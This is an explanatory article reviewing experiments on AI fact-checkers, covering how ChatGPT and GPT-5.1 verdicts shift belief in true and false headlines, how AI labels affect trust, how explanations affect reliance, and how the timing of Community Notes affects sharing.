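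The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Someone who believed 60 percent of the true headlines and 30 percent of the false ones would have a discernment of 30 points. ChatGPT's checks lowered average discernment by 4.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human-written checks raised it by 18 points.

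ChatGPT's verdicts explain much of this:

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines (20) | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| False headlines (20) | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When ChatGPT wrongly judged a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because its answers often began by saying that the event was possible. Neither its unsure verdicts on true headlines nor its 18 correct "false" verdicts significantly affected belief. Overall, the mistakes did readers some harm and the correct answers helped them little. The 13-point drop is based on only four headlines and the 9-point rise on only two, so the exact size of both effects is uncertain.

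The human checks had a large advantage because they were always right and began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the responses to the human checks a year later. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the importance of accuracy and clarity than for the idea that people ignore AI.

Another group could choose whether to open each of ChatGPT's checks. When ChatGPT correctly labeled a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The check probably didn't cause this. People may have opened checks mainly on headlines they already believed and ignored the answer. A browser tool that checks claims on request could have the same problem.

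### Do newer models change the result?

DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was outdated and that other models might give different results. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search in two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Each person rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbots judged between 80 and 91 percent of the headlines correctly, depending on the experiment and the type of headline.

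The table shows the average change in trust in the first and second experiments.

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.63, +0.19 |
| False headlines | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 | −0.49, −0.66 |

Newer models change the result, mainly because they are right more often. But the harm from a wrong verdict on a true headline was about as large as the benefit from a correct one. GPT-5.1's "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers had raised belief in them. One reason could be that GPT-5.1 had to begin with a clear label, while the uncertainty in ChatGPT's answers was spread through a paragraph.

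The chatbots would probably be less accurate on new claims. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so the answers were often already online. No participants rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change in ratings may come from answering the question again.

These figures make false alarms look more serious. In the earlier browser example, a checker raised 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones. If each flag changed a reader's trust as much as in the first experiment, the correct flags would remove about 14 points of misplaced trust (18 × 0.78), and the wrong ones would remove about 47 points of deserved trust (49 × 0.96).

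### Does it matter that the checker is an AI?

He and colleagues gave one chatbot left-leaning news sources and a left-leaning persona, and another right-leaning versions of both. Most people noticed the slant, but it made little difference to how closely they followed the chatbots' verdicts. The main exception was true headlines that went against a person's politics, where a chatbot from the other side raised trust less than a moderate-seeming one did.

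In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses differed by party when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Attributing a fact-check to AI may even help with some readers. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump. Fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. Labels attributed to AI worked best, while those attributed to independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased.

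Other research finds that AI labels reduce trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in whoever disclosed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) describes a similar result for online text in a survey of British adults. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), comments labelled as human-written had an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.88 for those labelled as AI-written. But unlabelled comments averaged 2.71, so the AI label lowered trust only relative to the human label.

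These results conflict less than they seem to. Hegemann compared AI with professional fact-checkers, whom many Republicans distrust, while *Label Over Logic?* compared it with an unspecified human. Also, most of the studies that found lower trust concern AI as the author of a text rather than as a checker of someone else's.

### A verdict, an explanation or the evidence?

People tend to follow wrong verdicts as well as right ones, so a good design should help them notice the wrong ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and eight claims. A small model, Qwen2.5-14B, had judged each claim, and the researchers picked claims so that half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could accept a verdict or ask for more research, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

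One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third also saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

| Shown with the evidence | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73 percent | 36 percent | 83 percent |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76 percent | 39 percent | 57 percent |
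| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71 percent | 32 percent | 55 percent |

The differences in acceptance between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. People liked the explanations, but they didn't become better at choosing which verdicts to accept, and they read less of the evidence. Participants in all three groups named the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions.

That result may depend on how easy the evidence was to reach. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people clicked on an AI system's links only 10 to 28 percent of the time. A browser tool could show the relevant passage beside the verdict instead of just a link. It should also name the source, which the experiment deliberately left out. Several participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and some trusted it more because it contained statistics.

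He and colleagues cite earlier studies that found adding detail makes fact-checks more effective. This is compatible with Warren and colleagues' result, because "more effective" usually means more persuasive, and half of the verdicts in Warren and colleagues' experiment were wrong.

Misleading claims are harder for both people and software to judge. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data with an automatic tool. The tool judged misleading claims correctly in only 12 of 29 cases, and the participants did so in 15. Most of the wrong verdicts, from both the tool and the participants, labelled these claims as verified. On claims that were neither misleading nor impossible to verify, the tool was right in 44 of 45 cases.

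### Do people stop checking for themselves?

Thirteen of the 22 participants in that study let the AI start and then decided for themselves. One gave up on the tool for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. These results suggest people don't always defer to AI, but a single session can't show what happens when they use it regularly.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

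The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. On new items afterwards, accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. At the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 7 points from the first session to the last, which could have been chance.

This is weak evidence that AI makes people permanently worse at spotting fakes. The study had no group without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues did find that people hadn't learned to do better alone. That is less surprising because the chatbot argued for the right answer, and the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong, so participants had little reason to practise doubting it.

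### What a visible note does to sharing

A fact-check can also help people who never read it, by making others less likely to pass on a false post. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after X displayed a Community Note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop of 62 percent, based on data on how 237,677 posts spread. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. The two percentages come from different posts and different estimates of what would have happened without a note, so the gap between them doesn't mean much.

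Notes can't undo the sharing that happened before they appeared. If a note cuts later reposts by a share *r*, and a share *s* of all the reposts a post would otherwise get come before the note, the total reduction is

*r* × (1 − *s*).

With *r* = 0.46, a note that appears after 20 percent of those reposts prevents 37 percent of the total, while one that appears after 80 percent prevents 9 percent.

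ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a visible note, although posts get most of their views in the first few hours. During two US hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims in ISD's sample got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear.

This helps explain two findings that seem to contradict each other. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the researchers who measured the large drop also found, in another analysis, that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. That analysis measured the effect of X introducing the programme, not the effect of a note on the post it was attached to. A note can greatly reduce later sharing of one post, but notes may still make little difference overall if most misleading posts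 get one late or not at all.

Speed may therefore be AI's most useful contribution. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, X's Community Writer proposed the first one 60 percent of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Its notes made up 52 percent of those displayed but got 55 percent of the views, which Miller and colleagues attribute to speed. But faster writing removes only part of the delay, because volunteers still have to rate each note.
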